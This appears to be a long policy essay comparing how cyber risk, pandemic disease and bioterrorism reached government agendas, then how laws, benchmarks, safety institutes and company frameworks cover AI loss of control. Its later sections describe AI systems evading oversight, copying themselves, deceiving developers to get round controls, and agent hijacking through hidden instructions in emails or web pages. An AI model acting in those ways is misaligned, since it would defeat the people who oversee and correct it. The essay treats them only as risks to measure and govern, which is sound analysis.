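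These critics show that officials talked mostly about catastrophe, but they don't show that work on the other problems shrank. Lawson writes only that the framing is "potentially diverting" attention and resources. The FBI's warning centre dealt with criminal intrusions from the start, and investigators pursued several large spying campaigns in these years. The categories also overlap. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline was both a crime and an attack on infrastructure. A criminal gang got in with a stolen password, which led the company to shut down the largest fuel pipeline in the United States for several days.

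Meinel (2006) goes much further in *Hoaxers, Hackers, and Policymakers*, alleging that false stories about an electronic Pearl Harbor led the FBI to divert money from terrorism to hackers, and that this may have contributed to the September 11 attacks. If so, a novel threat crowded out a familiar one. The 9/11 Commission found that the FBI's counterterrorism spending stayed fairly flat from 1998 to 2001, after tripling in the mid-1990s, which fits the allegation. But it also found that in 2000 the bureau had twice as many agents on drug enforcement as on counterterrorism, so drug cases probably competed for agents much more than hacking cases did.

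### What the analogy won

Defenders of the Pearl Harbor analogy can reply that milder warnings had failed. Ware's warnings had reached specialists but few politicians. Gorelick found it hard to get people to prioritize computer security because they "didn't see it in their everyday lives". Arquilla, who rejects the analogy, still asks how anyone would pass good laws without such a powerful image. Lawson concedes that scare tactics "seem to have paid off", and lists a White House coordinator, Cyber Command and several bills in Congress among the results.

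The analogy could even have increased spending on the problems it obscured. Suppose that without it the government would have spent $100 million on cybersecurity, including $80 million on espionage, crime and insecure software. With it, the government spends $300 million, but only a third goes to those three problems. They get $100 million, which is $20 million more than without the analogy, even though their share is smaller. If the total were below $240 million, a third of it would be less than the $80 million they would have received without the analogy. Nobody has the figures to tell whether the analogy raised or lowered spending on these problems.

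The analogy also may not have won much of the new money. CERT followed a real worm, Clinton's commission a real bombing, and Cyber Command a real breach. The clearest test came in October 2012, when Defense Secretary Leon Panetta warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" in a widely reported speech and urged Congress to pass a cybersecurity bill. The Senate blocked the bill a month later. Business groups opposed its new standards for infrastructure companies, and Panetta's warning did not change enough votes. In February 2013, President Obama issued an executive order that made the standards voluntary.

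## How pandemic risk reached government agendas

Unlike people who warned about cyberattacks in the 1990s, people who warned about new infectious diseases could point to several national disasters, including the influenza pandemic of 1918 and AIDS. Yet many experts in rich countries thought that vaccines and antibiotics had nearly beaten infectious disease, and governments had repeatedly cut spending on public health.

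### One name for many diseases

In May 1989 more than 200 scientists met in Washington to discuss "emerging viruses", a term coined by the virologist Stephen Morse, who chaired the conference. They were worried about new viruses such as HIV and about old microbes that were becoming resistant to drugs. Morse convened the meeting with Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel prize-winning biologist. In his keynote address, *Viruses and Humankind* (1989), Lederberg complained that the world's main health authorities were still inclined to sit back and wait.

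Lederberg then co-chaired the committee that wrote the Institute of Medicine's *Emerging Infections* (1992), the most widely cited statement of the scientists' case. King (2002) recounts in *Security, Disease, Commerce* that the committee wanted more money for outbreak detection, training, basic research, vaccines, drugs, and coordination between health agencies. The specialists therefore had proposals ready before most politicians had heard of the problem.

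Morse (1995) defined the new term "emerging infections" broadly, to include infections that had newly appeared in a population and those that had existed before but were rapidly becoming more common or more widespread. AIDS, Lyme disease and a dangerous form of food poisoning all qualified. Each had its own specialists, and none on its own would have justified a worldwide system for detecting outbreaks, but together they looked like a trend. Morse says in *Viral Traffic on the Move*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that the emphasis was on what the diseases had in common and on general measures, such as surveillance, that would work against many of them.

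Throughout the 1990s, scientists argued that an unknown pathogen would be one more case of a known kind of threat. This gave diseases that nobody had discovered yet a place on the agenda. A health ministry can pay for laboratories that identify viruses, even though it can't plan for a particular unknown one. Partly because of the scientists' argument, governments now have most of a template for dealing with an unknown pathogen.

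Journalists took the idea to the public. In 1992 Richard Preston described in the *New Yorker* an outbreak of a type of Ebola virus among laboratory monkeys in Reston, a suburb of Washington, and he expanded the article into the bestseller *The Hot Zone* (1994). The World Health Organization (WHO) set up a division for emerging diseases in 1995. In 1996, 36 medical journals in 21 countries devoted all or part of an issue to the subject. King notes that Americans became fascinated with the Ebola and West Nile viruses, although the United States had seen relatively few cases of either. Most Americans had never heard of Ebola before, so its unfamiliarity evidently did not prevent them from taking an interest.

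### The link to bioterrorism

The scientists and their allies also presented disease as a threat to American security and trade. King calls this shrewd, because it let them seek money through the Defense Department while health budgets were shrinking. The department also ran some of the best laboratories for monitoring outbreaks overseas. In 2000 AIDS became the first disease that the US government named a threat to national security, according to Koblentz's *Biosecurity Reconsidered* (2010).

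*Terrorists and biological weapons* (Wright, 2006) uses documents and interviews with nine people involved to show that few people in Washington connected terrorists with biological weapons at the end of the Cold War. That changed after the Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin in the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Sarin is a chemical weapon, but investigators found that the cult had also tried to spread anthrax. The anthrax attempts failed, even though the cult had about $1 billion in assets and some 20 scientists with graduate degrees. Sceptics thought the failure showed how difficult a biological attack was, but the biologist Joshua Lederberg thought the cult had broken a taboo and that others would follow.

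At a meeting of about 400 officials that July, Lederberg argued that natural and deliberate outbreaks posed "essentially identical problems". In both cases, doctors would have to identify the microbe early, limit its spread and treat the sick. Biodefence funding would therefore help public health even if no terrorist attacked, which made the funding hard to oppose.

President Clinton's interest came partly from another of Preston's books. In December 1997 the geneticist Craig Venter urged him to read *The Cobra Event*, a novel in which a mad scientist infects New York with an engineered virus. Like the makers of *WarGames*, Preston had help from insiders. Richard Danzig, a defence official, helped him gain access within the government, and a veteran of the old American germ weapons programme advised him. Clinton asked officials what they thought of the plot, and one at the Pentagon called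 it "theoretically plausible". The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Bad Medicine for Biological Terror* (2000) quotes Clinton as saying that the thought of a biological attack "keeps me awake at night".

Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism official, then set out to frighten the rest of the cabinet. In March 1998 he put about 40 senior officials through an exercise in which an invented hybrid virus spread across California and the Southwest. Nobody asked whether terrorists could make such a virus. In April, seven outside experts told Clinton that his fears were realistic, then proposed spending almost $2 billion over five years. Clarke had chosen the experts with help from Lederberg, Venter and others. Wright reports that six of the seven later worked for or advised biotechnology companies with biodefence contracts.

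The health department's budget for bioterrorism rose from $15.9 million in the 1998 fiscal year to $173.1 million in 1999 and $278 million in 2000. The 1999 budget included $51 million for a stockpile of medicines and $62 million to strengthen the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and local public health services, so preparation for natural outbreaks benefited immediately.

All this happened before bioterrorism had killed anyone in the United States. Wright cites a study of 269 alleged cases involving biological agents worldwide in the twentieth century, of which only 27 were substantiated and involved terrorist groups. The group used an agent or tried to in five of those 27 cases. Only one of the five hurt anybody: a cult in Oregon poisoned salad bars with salmonella, and nobody died. Bioterrorism was therefore much less familiar than car bombs or natural epidemics, but it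 still moved up the agenda.

Paul Pillar, deputy head of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, thought the focus on chemical and biological attacks came at the expense of defences against ordinary terrorism. He recalled that emergency exercises always simulated such an attack, "never a conventional kind of thing". If he was right, a novel threat was displacing a familiar one in the years before the September 11 attacks. Warnings about chemical and biological weapons may also have given terrorists ideas. In April 1999 Osama bin Laden's deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote that al Qaeda had become aware of these weapons only because its enemies kept saying they were worried about how simple they were to make.

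Many security officials remained unconvinced. In *Unprepared*, the sociologist Andrew Lakoff writes that this was because they weren't used to treating disease as a matter of national security and because a mass biological attack had never happened. Advocates responded in June 2001 with Dark Winter, an exercise in which former senior officials had to manage a smallpox attack. The designers studied 34 European outbreaks and based the rate of spread on a Yugoslav outbreak of 1972. They chose that rate because it would produce a crisis, not because it was the most likely. No decision open to the players could have prevented disaster. Like Eligible Receiver, the exercise could not show how likely an attack was.

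In autumn 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to news organisations and two US senators. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died. Collier and Lakoff's *The Problem of Securing Health* puts US spending on civilian biodefence that year at $294.8 million, though another count gives $414 million. By 2005, yearly spending had risen to about $7.6 billion.

Collier and Lakoff add that the meaning of such events is never self-evident, and the anthrax letters are a good example. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory. The attack therefore justified letting fewer people handle anthrax at least as much as it justified expanding biodefence. The government tightened its rules on dangerous microbes but also paid for many more laboratories to study them.

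Public health and security officials didn't always want the same things. In 2002 the government began a campaign to vaccinate up to ten million emergency and health workers against smallpox. Public health experts normally weigh the risk of a disease against the risk of the vaccine, but nobody knew how likely a smallpox attack was, and the vaccine occasionally killed people. Many hospital staff refused it, and the campaign vaccinated only about 40,000 people.

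### Did bioweapons research displace other research?

In March 2005 the journal *Science* published an open letter to the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. The microbiologist Richard Ebright organised the letter, and more than 750 colleagues signed it. The signatories had all received NIH grants in the field or helped to award them, according to California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds*. Miller's *NIH scientists criticize agency* reports that 77 scientists on the NIH's own staff also supported their criticism.

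The signatories said that prioritising biodefence had caused a "massive efflux of funding, institutions, and investigators" from other microbiology. They compared grants awarded from 1996 to 2000 with those from 2001 to January 2005. "Model" microbes are well-understood species that scientists study to learn how microbes work in general.

| Subject of grant | 1996–2000 | 2001–January 2005 | Change | Change in monthly rate |
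|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible bioweapons | 33 | 497 | 15 times as many | 17 times as many |
| Other model microbes | 490 | 289 | −41% | −32% |
| Other disease-causing microbes | 627 | 457 | −27% | −16% |

The last column corrects for the second period being eight months shorter than the first. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of the NIH that received most of the biodefence money, raised this as one of its objections in *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005). The correction makes the falls smaller but doesn't remove them.

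NIAID had two stronger objections to the letter's method. The signatories had counted grants from only four review panels, although 21 to 30 panels handled grants on how bacteria function. They had also searched grant summaries for the names of microbes, and a summary can mention plague even if the project is unrelated to the plague bacterium.

NIAID's main defence was that the money was new. Congress had added about $1.5 billion for biodefence research in 2003 and, NIAID argued, would have given it to another agency if the NIH had not received it. Budget figures allow a rough test of this defence. If biodefence had taken money from NIAID's other work, funding for that work should have grown more slowly than funding in the rest of the NIH, where there was no biodefence boom. Between 2002 and 2005, NIAID's non-biodefence budget grew by 23%, from $2.15 billion to $2.65 billion, while the non-biodefence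 budget of the rest of the NIH grew by 17%. The comparison can't rule out that Congress would have given the whole NIH a bigger increase if it had not been paying for biodefence.

The number of grants gives the critics a little more support. NIAID's main research grants outside biodefence rose to 3,478 in 2003, then fell to an estimated 3,280 in 2005, while its biodefence grants rose from 491 to 887. NIAID blamed the fall on rising costs, and its figures fit that explanation. Total spending on the other grants rose by 9% in those two years, but the average cost of each rose by 16%. Part of the shift was also relabelling, since biodefence money began paying for studies of anthrax and plague that general microbiology funds had once supported. Biodefence money also paid for work on tuberculosis, influenza and salmonella.

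NIAID was less convincing on whether researchers were leaving other fields for biodefence. Neither side counted such moves, but NIAID replied that these researchers would still be contributing to knowledge of infectious disease. However, if a team that studied how harmless bacteria divide switches to anthrax, basic microbiology loses that team, however much the total budget has grown.

Linking infectious disease to bioterrorism enlarged the infectious disease budget without an obvious loss of money elsewhere, though it may have drawn some scientists away from other work. Bioterrorism got the new money while critics defended research on common infections, so any crowding out was mostly of familiar threats by a less familiar one. The critics also defended basic research, which would be useful against a previously unknown microbe.

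### SARS, bird flu and Ebola

In 2003 a new coronavirus, SARS, spread from southern China to almost 30 countries. The Chinese government at first concealed how bad the outbreak was. International law didn't oblige it to report the outbreak, because the International Health Regulations, the treaty on the spread of disease across borders, required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever at the time. The WHO's members had agreed in 1995 to revise the regulations, but made slow progress until SARS made the work urgent. They adopted the new version in 2005.

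Under the revised regulations, a government must notify the WHO of an outbreak within 24 hours if it meets any two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it could spread to other countries, and it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. This duty applies even if nobody has identified the cause, so the regulations cover unknown diseases. SARS killed fewer than 800 people, but it arrived when the specialists were already revising the regulations.

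*Crisis! How emergency preparedness logic changes global health policy* (2018) connects the regulations to the idea of preparedness behind the American bioterrorism exercises. In *The generic biothreat, or, how we became unprepared* (2008), Lakoff describes how health and security officials had come to see infectious disease as something to prepare for as well as prevent.

John Barry's *The Great Influenza*, a history of the 1918 pandemic, prompted the US influenza plan of 2005. President George W. Bush read it that summer and told his staff to draw up a national strategy. A strain of bird flu was then spreading through poultry in Asia and killing about half of the few people known to have caught it. In November Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion, and Congress provided about $6.1 billion over the following months. Influenza was an old and well-understood threat, and Congress funded preparations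 for it before any pandemic had begun.

In 2006 Congress passed the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, which covered both bioterrorism and natural outbreaks. It created a senior preparedness post in the health department and an agency, BARDA, which pays companies to develop vaccines and drugs that have little commercial market.

Ebola was well known long before it killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa between 2013 and 2016, but its notoriety had done little to prepare anyone for an epidemic. A Canadian government laboratory had developed a promising vaccine about ten years before the outbreak, but nobody had paid for trials in people. The WHO had roughly halved its budget for outbreaks and crises, from $469 million for 2012–13 to $228 million for 2014–15. It declared an international emergency in August 2014, more than four months after Guinea confirmed the outbreak. That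 December, the US Congress approved about $5.4 billion in emergency funds.

### What lasted between outbreaks

White House staffing for health security is a good measure of how attention to pandemic risk rose and fell. Clinton created a post for it on the National Security Council in 1998. Bush abolished the post in 2001 and restored it after the anthrax letters. Barack Obama merged it into another office in 2009 and set up a new one after Ebola. Donald Trump's staff broke that one up in 2018, and Joe Biden brought it back in 2021. Administrations closed the office when they took over or reorganised, and usually reopened it after an outbreak.

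Much of the money came in emergency packages, which run out. The CDC's grants to help states and cities prepare for health emergencies fell from about $940 million in 2002 to about $675 million in 2019, before adjusting for inflation. Preparation also brings politicians little credit if nothing happens, and it can embarrass them. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came, and some of them developed a rare form of paralysis.

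Spending can fall for reasons other than neglect. A government that has built a laboratory or stocked a warehouse doesn't have to pay for it again the next year, though it still has to pay the laboratory's staff and replace used or expired supplies.

Measures lasted best when they had their own budget and someone outside government who wanted them to continue. The stockpile of 1998 still exists, but officials handed out about 85 million of its high-grade masks during the swine flu pandemic of 2009 and never replaced most of them. The *New York Times* reported in 2021 that for most of the previous decade, the government had spent nearly half of the stockpile's annual budget on anthrax vaccine from a single company, while plans to buy masks repeatedly lost out on funding. This is a much clearer case of crowding out than anything in the microbiologists' letter, because both purchases had to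 come from the same limited budget. Masks would have helped against almost any infection that spreads through the air, while anthrax vaccine protects against one microbe.

A law requiring preparedness work doesn't guarantee that anyone will do it. In 2022 Congress required the White House to have a permanent office for pandemic preparedness, and in 2025 the Trump administration left it with hardly any staff. BARDA kept operating on annual funding after many provisions of the 2006 act expired in September 2023. But its work changed in August 2025, when the health department began winding down 22 of its mRNA vaccine projects, worth almost $500 million.

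### Disease X

In February 2018 the WHO added "Disease X" to its list of diseases that most urgently needed research. The other entries were known threats such as Ebola, Lassa fever and SARS. Disease X stood for a serious international epidemic caused by a pathogen not yet known to infect people. The entry was meant to reserve attention for a threat that had not been identified. British planners had failed to do this when they let influenza represent every large pandemic.

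The clearest spending on Disease X before COVID-19 came from the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), a fund that governments and charities had launched after the Ebola epidemic. CEPI awarded up to $53 million to three groups, at Imperial College London, the University of Queensland and the German company CureVac, to develop methods for making vaccines quickly against any new pathogen. But it had invited the proposals in 2017, before the WHO used the name Disease X. Congress had approved about a hundred times as much for Ebola in one month.

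None of the three groups had produced an approved COVID-19 vaccine by the end of the emergency. The Oxford and Moderna vaccines benefited from earlier research on MERS, a known relative of the new virus. Studying a named pathogen had helped more than preparing for an unnamed one, although $53 million was too little to test the second approach fairly.

Before 2020, the term "Disease X" changed how people talked about pandemic risk more than it changed spending. COVID-19 then brought in far more money than the term had. In 2024, scientists convened by the WHO proposed organising research around whole families of viruses and bacteria, so that work on one member would help with an unknown relative. A US bill called the Disease X Act, introduced in 2023, expired without a vote in the full House or Senate.

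Even at its best, the placeholder would have depended on unknown viruses resembling known ones. A similar entry for AI systems escaping control could draw on much less existing work.

### How pandemics compare with cyber risk

Specialists in cyber risk and pandemic disease spent years preparing their case before presidents paid attention. Both threats reached a president partly through a story that insiders had helped to write. Advocates linked both to terrorism, citing the Oklahoma City bombing for cyber risk and the Tokyo attack for disease, and then used exercises to make officials experience failure.

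The two histories overlap, which weakens these similarities as evidence. In May 1998 Clinton announced PDD-63 together with a new directive on counterterrorism, and Clarke had drafted both. Lakoff says there were then many candidates to fill what Senator Sam Nunn called the "threat blank" left by the Cold War. Both successes may be partly due to the same White House looking for new dangers.

Pandemic and cyber risk differed mostly in what institutions already existed for them. Health agencies existed long before 1989, so linking pandemics to terrorism enlarged old offices, whereas cyber risk needed new ones. Governments also accepted a binding international duty to report outbreaks, but there is still no such duty for cyberattacks. Attention to cyber risk seems to have lapsed less, probably because attacks happen every day and companies spend heavily on protection all year round. Past pandemics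 killed more people, but they were too far apart to keep budgets steady.

Both threats reached the agenda, so studying them can't show how often neglected threats stay neglected. Suppose experts were warning about 20 neglected threats in 1990, and only two reached the agenda, both with help from a popular book or film. If ten of the other 18 also had a popular book or film, then ten of the 12 threats that had one still didn't reach the agenda. Someone who looked only at the two successes would think a popular book or film nearly always worked.

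A fairer test would start from an old list of warnings and follow every entry, including those now mostly forgotten. Lakoff names several candidates from the late 1990s, such as nuclear proliferation, the year-2000 computer problem and the rise of China, but officials in Washington were already discussing all of them. The list would also have to include warnings that officials never discussed, which are much harder to find because few people wrote about them.

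## Which risks AI laws, company policies and tests cover

Researchers at MIT sorted 1,725 AI risks from 74 earlier frameworks into 24 categories, including some that officials rarely mention. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) counts how many US federal documents on AI cover each category.

The analysis covered 684 documents, including bills, laws, executive orders and agency guidance, whose last major step came between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored every document on every risk. A brief mention of a risk received the middle score. The top score required explicit measures against the risk, usually set out in a paragraph or more.

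### What federal documents mention

Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm appear in 112 of the 684 documents, 48 of which discuss them in detail. AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, the category closest to loss of control, appears in 38, ten of which discuss it in detail. Multi-agent risks, such as AI systems colluding or setting off each other's failures, appear in nine, one of which discusses them in detail.

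The figures for weapons may be too low, because the appendix to Hung and colleagues' paper swaps the definition of weapons and cyberattacks with the definition of fraud. If the language model followed the definitions rather than the headings, 160 documents cover weapons and cyberattacks, 62 in detail, which is three or four times as often as they cover AI pursuing its own goals.

Another category, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", complicates the comparison. It appears in 123 documents, 40 of which cover it in detail. It includes abilities that could cause mass harm through a malicious user, a misaligned system or a malfunction, such as weapons development, deception and self-copying. If all 123 documents were about loss of control and none were among the 38 already counted, loss of control would have 161 documents, about level with the higher figure for weapons. The gap would be wider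 than it looks if all 123 were about weapons instead. The actual gap is probably between these extremes.

Hung and colleagues suggest that risks which match established regulatory categories, such as privacy and the security of AI systems, get more mentions and are likely to get more practical detail than risks that "lack such a template", such as multi-agent risks. The counts support the claim about mentions, since security flaws in AI systems come first with 332 documents, and privacy has 184. But documents that mention these two risks are no more likely to go into detail than those that mention AI pursuing its own goals. The share is 22% for security flaws and 26% for each of the other two. It is higher for weapons and cyberattacks, at about 40% on either set of figures, but weapons are not among the paper's examples of established categories.

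Other categories fit the explanation even less well. The United States has had a federal environmental agency since 1970, yet only 38 documents mention environmental harm from AI, and two of those discuss it in detail. Unemployment and inequality appear in 36, although the country has had a labour department for more than a century. Competitive dynamics, meaning a race between companies or countries that leads them to release unsafe systems, appear in 251, even though no agency is responsible for slowing such a race.

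National security may explain more of the coverage than templates do. The documents mention it more often than any other sector, in 415 of the 684. Weapons, hacking and rivalry with China all concern defence and intelligence officials, while data centres' electricity use mostly concerns others.

A low count can also mean that existing law is already adequate. The collection includes only documents that deal directly with AI, so it leaves out general laws against biological weapons, hacking and pollution. Hardly any general laws cover loss of control, so it would probably fall further behind weapons if the count included all laws.

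### Comparing the counts with expert ratings

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about the same 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what others said and why. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

Experts rated only the risks they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy or privacy.

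Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks had the highest average severity ratings, each at 3.49 out of 5, followed by power centralisation at 3.47 and false information at 3.44. AI pursuing its own goals was not in the top five. In the study, 125 experts (46.0%) said they knew the subject of that risk.

The experts did estimate its chance of causing a catastrophe, at 9% if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective measures and eight points higher if they carried on as before. The table compares the higher figure, about 17%, with the figures for other risks if nobody takes extra measures.

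| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detail | Experts' chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance failure | 267 | 107 | 14% |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 41 | 17% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 | 22% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 112 or 160 | 48 or 62 | 21% |
| False information | 91 | 25 | 13% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 | About 17% |
| Power centralisation | 21 | 1 | 18% |

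The experts thought weapons and cyberattacks were about a quarter more likely to cause a catastrophe than AI pursuing its own goals. Three or four times as many documents cover weapons and cyberattacks as cover AI pursuing its own goals, and five or six times as many cover them in detail. When all 272 experts chose up to three risks that most concerned them, weapons also came first. The experts' views therefore match the order in the documents, but the difference in their ratings is too small to explain the gap in coverage.

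They also thought the risk from loss of control could be reduced, expecting practical measures to cut the chance of catastrophe by eight points for AI pursuing its own goals and nine for weapons. This is some evidence that loss of control gets less attention than it deserves, but Saeri and colleagues did not ask what the measures would be or what they would cost.

The percentages are also uncertain. Experts disagreed most about risks without past cases, including misalignment, and some wrote that today's AI has no goals of its own. People who specialise in a risk may be unusually worried about it, and each risk had a different group of specialists. Uuk and colleagues looked at experiments and rated loss of control only "weakly plausible".

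The mismatch between expert concern and coverage is larger for power centralisation, in which AI concentrates wealth and power in a few hands. Only weapons worried more experts, yet power centralisation appears in 21 documents and only one covers it in detail. Governments have broken up monopolies for more than a century, so the lack of a template can't be the main reason for this gap. Hung and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to agree on how to share benefits.

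The counts also have weaknesses. Before the full analysis, the researchers compared language models with human reviewers on only six documents. MIT warns that the model tends to credit a document with covering a risk when it only contains language about governance. This error inflates small counts the most proportionally. If the model wrongly credited each risk with ten documents, the true figures for weapons and AI pursuing its own goals would be 102 and 28, and the ratio between them would be larger.

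The collection also consists mostly of proposals, and a bill backed only by the senator who introduced it counts as much as a major executive order. That is acceptable for measuring what Congress and federal agencies are discussing, but it shows little about which rules companies must follow.

### Loss of control in European and Californian law

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, completed in July 2025, gives loss of control the same formal standing as weapons. Companies can sign the code to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. It names four systemic risks that developers of the most powerful models must assess: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. For each risk they identify, developers must define measurable levels, including at least one the model has not yet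 reached.

The code also lists 13 capabilities and nine behavioural tendencies for developers to examine. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) links seven of these 22 to loss of control, five to cyber offence and four to CBRN. The longer list for loss of control makes sense because that danger may depend on several abilities at once.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. It applies if a model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. Large developers must publish a framework for assessing and managing these risks, including those from models they use only internally. A company that breaks its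 own framework can be penalized up to $1 million per violation (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*).

SB 53 is weaker on reporting. Developers must report a loss of control if it causes death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception happens outside a test and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If a system escapes without deceiving anyone and its developer recovers it before it hurts anyone, the developer may not have to tell the state.

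Both laws are evidence against the idea that legislators overlook a threat until they have handled something similar. But AI safety specialists had unusual influence over these laws. Yoshua Bengio, who led the International AI Safety Report, helped chair the drafting of the European code, and SB 53 drew on the expert report that Governor Newsom commissioned. As with cyber risk in the 1980s, specialists had proposals ready when politicians wanted them.

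### What the tests measure

A law can require developers to assess a risk before anyone has a good test for it. Prandi and colleagues searched six benchmarks (standard sets of questions for comparing AI models) for questions that test the code's 22 capabilities and tendencies. They had a language model classify all 194,955 questions, after checking its classifications against people's on 597 of them. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or do AI research on its own.

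Familiar threats got almost as few questions, with only 17 on CBRN and 31 on hacking. About 105,000 questions tested whether a model makes things up, and 56,000 tested for bias.

The choice of benchmarks largely explains these results. AI companies commonly report five of the six, and most of the six are general tests. The largest, MMLU, has 115,700 questions on 57 school and professional subjects. Two others test common sense and difficult reasoning, and a fourth contains very hard expert questions. The remaining two test for social bias and for repeating popular falsehoods. Prandi and colleagues' own survey of company reports showed that OpenAI and Anthropic were using a set of biosecurity tests, but they left it out. They also acknowledge that companies commission specialist tests and often keep the results confidential.

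A test's format also limits which risks it can cover. Written questions can test whether a model knows how a toxin works, but to find out whether it would hide from its monitors, testers have to give it tools, a task and a simulated computer network, then watch what it does. Most of the 813 questions that Prandi and colleagues classed under misalignment came from philosophy exams and asked about ethical theories.

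Tests for self-copying did exist by then. In April 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, 65 tasks that test the abilities a model would need to copy itself, such as obtaining computing power and its own weights. The finding that no questions covered self-copying therefore applies only to the six benchmarks.

Prandi and colleagues write that testing for made-up facts and bias "crowds out" the evaluation of other risks. Their figures don't show this, because they come from a single date and count questions rather than effort. For instance, the bias benchmark's creators produced its 58,492 questions by putting different groups and names into a few hundred sentence patterns. Even if they hadn't, there might still be no questions about self-copying.

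A more recent comparison, *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on safety tests. Its public dashboard, dated September 2026, rates 18 models on the code's four risks, using 1,188 questions and requests from 19 benchmarks. Of the benchmarks that affect the scores, eleven cover manipulation, three cover cyber offence, two cover CBRN and one covers loss of control.

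That one benchmark uses multiple-choice questions to test whether a model picks answers that favor gaining power or resources, ensuring its own survival, or siding with other AI systems against the people running it. The researchers also put the questions into invented workplace scenarios, but these still measure which answer a model picks, not whether it can escape. Anthropic's models scored 75.4 out of 100 on loss of control, the best result of any company, based on this benchmark alone.

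Emmerson and colleagues chose the benchmarks they thought gave the clearest evidence, so they may have left out other tests of loss of control. CBRN has only one more benchmark than loss of control, and manipulation has far more than either. Many manipulation tests use questions about politics or human rights, which are easy to pose in writing. Ease of testing seems to affect the number of benchmarks for each risk at least as much as familiarity does.

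### What government institutes look for

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus its evaluations on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Anyone who wants CAISI to work on loss of control therefore has to show that the risk is demonstrable, which is hard for a threat without past cases.

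CAISI can still study parts of the problem as computer security. Its staff have tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page and an AI agent follows them. But these tests may miss an agent that breaks its developer's rules when no attacker is involved.

Britain's institute had already changed its name in February, but its staff kept studying loss of control and published RepliBench two months later. Each institute's tests are therefore a better guide to the risks it covers than its new name. Having staff on the subject before the name change probably helped the British work survive.

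### What companies have thresholds for

A company can mention a risk in its frontier safety framework without committing to act on it. A threshold is a stronger sign of priority, because it specifies what a model would have to do before the company adds safeguards or stops.

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists the threats covered by each of the 12 frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. Eleven cover biological or chemical weapons, and eleven cover cyberattacks or malware. Only four, those of Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver and xAI, name loss of control, misalignment or self-copying. Microsoft's covers the similar threat of "advanced autonomy". Six cover automated AI research, which could lead to loss of control if AI systems improved faster than people could check them.

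The thresholds of four leading companies show the difference in more detail. The table covers the versions that METR compared.

| Company | Threshold for biological or chemical weapons | Threshold for loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons | None directly, though there is one for automated AI research |
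| OpenAI | The model meaningfully helps novices create a known biological or chemical threat | None directly, though there is one for AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | The model helps people with few or moderate resources enough to add severe expected harm | The model can reason and act stealthily enough that it might undermine human control |
| xAI | The model answers 1 in 20 or more restricted requests | The model lies in half or more of the cases on an honesty test |

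The weapons thresholds mostly specify who would get help and what they could do with it. Testers can check this with a randomised trial, in which some novices get the AI model, others get only the internet, and experts compare their work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes rapid progress from informal demonstrations to such trials. The thresholds for loss of control concern the model's own abilities and tendencies, so no comparison group can show how likely it is to escape.

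xAI does have a measurable threshold for loss of control, but a lax one. A model could lie in 49% of the cases and still pass. The company presumably wouldn't release a model that helped with 49% of dangerous requests about weapons.

According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), Anthropic's framework listed self-copying as an ability that might need a threshold later. But its threshold for cyber operations was also provisional, although cyberattacks are a familiar threat. OpenAI put self-copying on a list of abilities to study, without a threshold. The same list included nuclear and radiological weapons, although nuclear weapons are a familiar threat too. The company may have thought that a chatbot would be little help in getting enriched uranium or plutonium, which is what a bomb-maker needs most.

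OpenAI requires its strictest safeguards for threats without precedent. Its "High" thresholds cover models that significantly increase existing dangers, while its "Critical" thresholds cover new kinds of threat "with no ready precedent". For a "Critical" model, safeguards must be in place during development, not just before release. However, OpenAI sets these thresholds only for the three categories it tracks, which are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and self-improvement, so an unprecedented danger outside them has no threshold.

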